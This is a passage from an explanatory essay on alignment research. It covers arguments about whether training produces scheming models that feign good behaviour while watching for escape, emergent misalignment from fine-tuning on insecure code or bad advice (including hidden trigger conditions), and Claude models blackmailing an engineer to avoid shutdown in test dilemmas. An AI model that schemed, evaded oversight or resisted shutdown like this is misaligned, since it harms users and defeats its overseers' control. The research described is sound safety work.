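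A schemer's simpler goal may give it only a small advantage, because a pointer to any concept the model already has is short, as it was for "diamond". Carlsmith conservatively assumes that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a million of a large model's trillion weights. On that assumption, having a simpler goal saves the schemer at most 0.0001% of the weights.

But the schemer has to do more reasoning. It must work out that doing well in training serves its goal, keep checking whether it has a real chance to escape, and avoid falling for fake chances set up by its trainers. Carlsmith compares this to planning a coup in a police state where the police constantly try to trick people into attempting one. If the model can take 10,000 steps in a row for each input, and deciding to play along takes ten of them, the decision uses 0.1% of its computation. That is a thousand times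 the share of weights it saves.

The comparison is rough, as he says. The two percentages measure different things, and nobody knows how many weights count as much as one step of computation in training. A model with a memory could also reach its conclusion once and store it. But then the stored rule, "do well in training", would produce the good behaviour by itself, and further training might remove the original goal as useless, in which case the model would no longer be a schemer.

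Developers could try to discourage the extra thinking by giving models less time or computation. According to the notes on his analysis, Hubinger doubts this is practical, because a strong bias towards speed would make the models uncompetitive.

These totals may not decide the outcome if training can reach some solutions more easily than others, so Hubinger also considers a world in which the path training takes matters. A model might begin with a rough goal, such as collecting gold coins in the current training run, and then learn how its training works. Training could turn this goal into a Luther-style pointer through small corrections, each improving performance less than the one before. Or it could change the goal to collecting gold coins in all future runs. This small change would improve performance at once, because the model would then have a reason to do everything its trainers want.

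Researchers have found support for both pictures. Copies of the language model BERT given the same further training sometimes generalised very differently, which suggests that the path of training matters. But networks that learn modular addition end up with an exact algorithm even after a long period of memorising their training examples. Hubinger leaned slightly towards the view that the path doesn't matter, and expected deceptive alignment in either case.

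Carlsmith guesses that the extra thinking counts against schemers more than their simpler goals count in their favor. But he says both effects could easily be negligible, since they may matter less than how early the developers stop training or how much room they give the model to write down its reasoning. The argument he takes most seriously is a loose version of the counting argument, that the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight because there are many ways to end up with a schemer. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed AIs that are sophisticated enough to scheme and that developers train with ordinary methods. Belrose and Pope reject both the loose and strict versions of the argument, and suggest a chance of 0.1% or less for schemers that arise without anyone intending them.

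## A language model fine-tuned on bad advice

Nobody has measured how much simpler or more complex a schemer's mechanism is than a kind AI's. Researchers have come closer for a cruder sort of bad character. They took well-behaved language models, trained them a little further on one narrow fault, and found that many began to behave badly in general. They then tested whether general bad behaviour was easier to learn than the narrow fault alone.

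### From insecure code to praise for Nazis

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 and called it *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant always supplied code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and offered dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

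One mechanism that fits the training examples is "write insecure code when someone asks for code, and otherwise behave as before". Another is "be a malicious assistant". The second needs only one familiar concept, while the first needs a fault and a rule about when it applies. If the simplicity argument is right, training should tend to produce the malicious assistant, although no developer would want it.

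The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) adds that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. Models did not become misaligned when they were trained on secure code, or when they were trained on the same insecure code but the user had asked for it as material for a security course. The second control is more interesting, because the code is the same and only what it implies about the assistant changes.

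Two later results make that control look less reliable. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, after training on the security-course version, does misbehave broadly if the prompt says that the task is for educational purposes. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a 14-billion-weight model, the security-course versions gave misaligned answers more often (4.5 to 8.0% of the time) than the insecure-code versions (1.8 to 5.2%), the opposite of the expected order.

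The broad effect is robust. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while none of the sets of correct answers did. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank and start a Ponzi scheme.

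The models may have become misaligned partly because they forgot their safety training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) take this possibility seriously in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, since any further training can overwrite what a model learned before. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and bad advice made it broadly misaligned to a similar degree.

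Wang and colleagues got the same effect from reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, so they suggested that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Like the diamond plan's claim about reusing a concept, this is about length *given* the pretrained network. (A training run includes a lot of rewards, though, so the total information need not be small.)

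### Comparing the broad and narrow solutions

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues wanted to know why models learn the broad solution. In 2025 they produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as half a billion weights, and with a rank-1 change to a single weight matrix. Two lists of numbers completely describe such a change, so it has little room for a long list of special cases. Wang and colleagues report that some of their 14-billion-weight models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying 99% coherent.

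The next step was to build the narrow solution for comparison. Ordinary training on bad medical advice doesn't produce a model that is bad only at medicine, so the researchers added a penalty for changed behaviour on other topics:

L(θ) + λ × D(θ, θ₀)

Here L is the loss on the bad advice, θ the new weights, θ₀ the original weights and λ the strength of the penalty. D is the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two models' probabilities match for every possible next word and grows as those probabilities differ more.

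They then compared the broad and narrow solutions in two ways. If Δ is the change that fine-tuning made to the weights, and ‖Δ‖ is its norm, the comparisons are roughly:

efficiency: L(θ₀ + cΔ/‖Δ‖), the loss when the change has size c

stability: average of L(θ₀ + Δ + εu) − L(θ₀ + Δ), the extra loss after a random nudge u of size ε

The broad solution takes a smaller change to the weights and is more stable than the narrow one, according to the summary of the results in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025). After a little more training without the penalty, the narrow solution's bad behaviour spread to other topics.

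Efficiency is the weight-norm sense of simplicity, but measured from the pretrained model instead of from zero. Stability is closer to the share of weight space, because a solution that still works after small random changes to its weights has many neighbours that work about as well. But stability covers only the neighbourhood of one solution. Many separate narrow solutions could together take up more of weight space than one broad solution, as the exotic rivals together did under the simplicity prior. Neither test measures program length.

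### How a narrow change can be larger

A toy example shows where the difference in size might come from. Suppose a model's tendency to give bad advice is w₁ + w₂m, where m is +a for medical questions and −a for all others. The number a measures how sharply the model separates medicine from everything else. Both weights start at zero, and fine-tuning has to raise the tendency on medical questions to 5.

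| Separation a | Size of the smallest change | Its effect on other questions | Size of the narrow change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 25.1 |

When the model barely distinguishes medicine from other topics, the smallest change spreads almost completely to those topics, and a change that affects only medicine has to be five times as large. When the model separates them sharply, the smallest change affects only medicine. If the random nudges grow with the size of the change, they also disrupt the larger, narrow change more, so efficiency and stability may partly reflect the same difference in size.

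The penalty itself could have made the narrow solution large and fragile, since penalties of this kind can interfere with learning. When Kaczér and colleagues applied one to the training data, a model could no longer learn arithmetic puzzles in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings. Measuring narrow solutions that researchers had reached by another method would help test this.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice with several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate, hoping that one run would fit the advice equally well but behave better elsewhere. No run clearly did, and the apparent differences shrank as they tested more questions. In most of their experiments, broad misbehaviour increased as the training loss fell. However, they varied only the schedule, and did so on only one dataset.

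One theory, which would make the broad solution even easier to learn, holds that the model's weights have a flat direction along which its character can change without harming its existing abilities. Nadaf tested this around the original model and found no such direction. The loss grew with the square of the distance, as at any ordinary minimum, and it curved on average about seven times as sharply along the directions that carry the bad character as along random ones. A small change to the weights in a sharply curved direction has a large effect on behaviour, which would fit the finding that the broad solution needs only a small change.

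### Characters from pretraining

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features, then checked which ones became more active after training on bad advice. They called the feature with the strongest control over misalignment the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it responds most to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned versions behave better. Several other important features were related to sarcasm, including one for long passages of satirical bad advice.

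Their explanation is that a model learns many characters, or *personas*, during pretraining, because it has to predict text by all sorts of people. Some of these characters would give bad car advice. Making them more active raises the probability of the training answers, and also of everything else the characters would do. Reasoning models that had been rewarded for wrong answers sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

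Picking one of 2.1 million features takes 21 bits, which is a rough description length for the toxic character. "Toxic character, but only on medical questions" needs a second feature for the topic, or 42 bits in all, so the simplicity prior would make the broad version about two million times as likely. This assumes the model has no single feature for a narrower character who gives bad medical advice. But human writing contains plenty of quack doctors, so "quack" may also be a single feature. Description length alone therefore can't explain why the model learns the toxic character instead of the quack.

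Different kinds of bad advice do seem to act through the same parts of a model. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. For each version, they ranked 368 *attention heads*, the units that move information between words, by how far each pushed the model towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. With random rankings, the chance of even one such head would be about one in a thousand. Then they replaced the output of the top five heads with the original model's:

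| Training data | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These rates come from only nine questions, and five heads don't account for all of the medical model's behaviour. All three versions started from the same model, so the results show that fine-tuning on different data makes use of the same mechanism, but not that different models would develop it.

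Nadaf found that the mechanism behind the misaligned answers exists before the fine-tuning. He had a model read identical answers twice, once after the speaker was described as dangerously reckless and once after the speaker was described as careful. The difference in the model's internal activity was similar across four unrelated topics. When he removed the few directions that make up this difference throughout training on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. When he added the directions to the original model, which had not been trained on bad advice, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

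Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on. Nadaf notes that he measured both outcomes on the same alignment scale, so he can't tell whether he removed a tendency to misbehave or the ability to represent a bad character. Still, we would expect this result if the model learns to give bad advice *by* becoming a reckless character and has no separate, narrower mechanism for learning it.

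### Bad behaviour with a switch

A few well-chosen training examples can make the narrow solution much easier to reach by ruling out the broad one, as with the coin in CoinRun. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5% extra examples of good behaviour on general topics, choosing ones that misaligned models predicted especially poorly. In a 7-billion-weight model trained on bad medical advice, the share of misaligned answers to general questions fell from 19.75% to 1.48%, while the share for medical questions stayed at about 52%.

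These models may be less narrow than they look. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that lengthening the test questions substantially changes the measured rate of misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in good examples can hide the bad character instead of removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, as were 4.3% of its answers to a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry.

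The same thing happened with insecure code. After training on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation, GPT-4o seemed aligned on the standard questions, but when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a quarter of its answers were misaligned. Further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour didn't remove the effect.

These models learned a generally bad character that switches on in response to anything resembling the bad part of the training data. This is neither of the two mechanisms we started with. The models didn't just learn to poison fish dishes, because the fishing-trip question, which isn't about food, also triggers the bad behavior. The mixed data ruled out the simplest explanation, and training seems to have produced the next simplest, which keeps the broad concept and adds a condition.

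Whether a lesson stays in its original context also depends on how unusual that context is. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, taught models four habits, such as mentioning goblins in every answer or praising the user before solving a problem. During training, each model received one of 15 fixed instructions, which ranged from "You are a helpful assistant" to various odd characters. They defined the narrowness of a habit as

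narrowness = rate under the training instruction − average rate under other instructions

Across 120 fine-tuned models, habits stayed narrower when the training instruction put the model in an internal state further from its usual one, with a correlation of 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other. The researchers also moved one instruction, for a playful character, closer to the model's default before teaching the habits. The narrowness of the flattery habit then fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but that of the goblin habit fell only from 61.9 to 51.3.

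Zhao and colleagues explain this by proposing that a default character influences all the others, so changing it changes them too. The toy example predicts the same pattern without any characters, because the smallest change spreads further between contexts with similar representations. Their correlation therefore doesn't show that characters are responsible. Nadaf's experiments are better evidence that they are, because he turned the misbehaviour on and off using directions he had defined by a description of the speaker.

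### Good behaviour that doesn't spread

If fine-tuning selects a character, teaching a model to behave well in a few situations should make it good in general. When researchers at Anthropic tried to improve the behaviour of its Claude models, they found that this doesn't always work.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to correct some Claude models that had behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI did nothing wrong. Although the training cases closely resembled the test, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the AI in the training examples also discussed its ethical reasons.

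Training so close to the test did little to improve behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training on conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice worked better. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the test score as much as about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model also did best in a broader audit.

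The persona explanation can account for this. An AI that turns down an opportunity for blackmail might be conscientious, or it might have learned to recognise this particular trap. The refusal fits both, but a careful explanation of why blackmail is wrong fits the conscientious character much better. Insecure code written without a warning may likewise be stronger evidence about its author than a single refusal is. Kutasov and colleagues favour a similar explanation, that models learn ethical reasoning from their best data and not just correct answers, but they say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

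Good behaviour can also spread easily when the model already has a good character to return to. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which almost eliminated the misalignment. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced misalignment to 0.5%. But Dubiński and colleagues' findings suggest that a model that passes the standard questions after such training might still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad data.

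What a model reads before fine-tuning also affects what it learns from it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how they were meant to behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could still end up with different values, so the documents must have changed which explanation of the alignment examples was easiest to learn.

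### Villains in life and in text

The bad character is clearly natural in the sense that humans are familiar with it. It also seems short to describe for a model that already has it, and models from several companies learn something like it. But all of these models learned from human writing, so the similarity could come from our stories rather than from any pattern in how people or AIs behave.

Some of it probably comes from stories. In real life, someone who gives reckless advice about brakes may be careless about other things too, but very few such people would tell a stranger to rob a bank. That answer sounds more like a comic villain, and several of the features that Wang and colleagues found respond to fiction and satire. The character also varies with the training data, so the models seem to learn several related characters rather than a single concept of evil. Models trained on insecure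 code talked more about wanting control, and those trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice.

Kutasov and colleagues have more direct evidence that stories affect a model's behaviour. They think Claude treated the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from science fiction about how AIs act. In a related test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's principles, together with new stories about admirable AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. If new documents and stories can change the model's behaviour this much, what it learns about how AIs act probably depends at least partly on what people happen to have written.

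Whether a speaker cares about the listener's interests affects their advice about medicine, money and code, so tracking this would help any system that has to predict people. Even a learner that had never read a novel might form this concept, so it may not be just a literary convention. Researchers could test this by training agents in a simulated world where some inhabitants help them and others cheat them, rewarding the agents for one kind of cheating, and checking whether they take up the other kinds.
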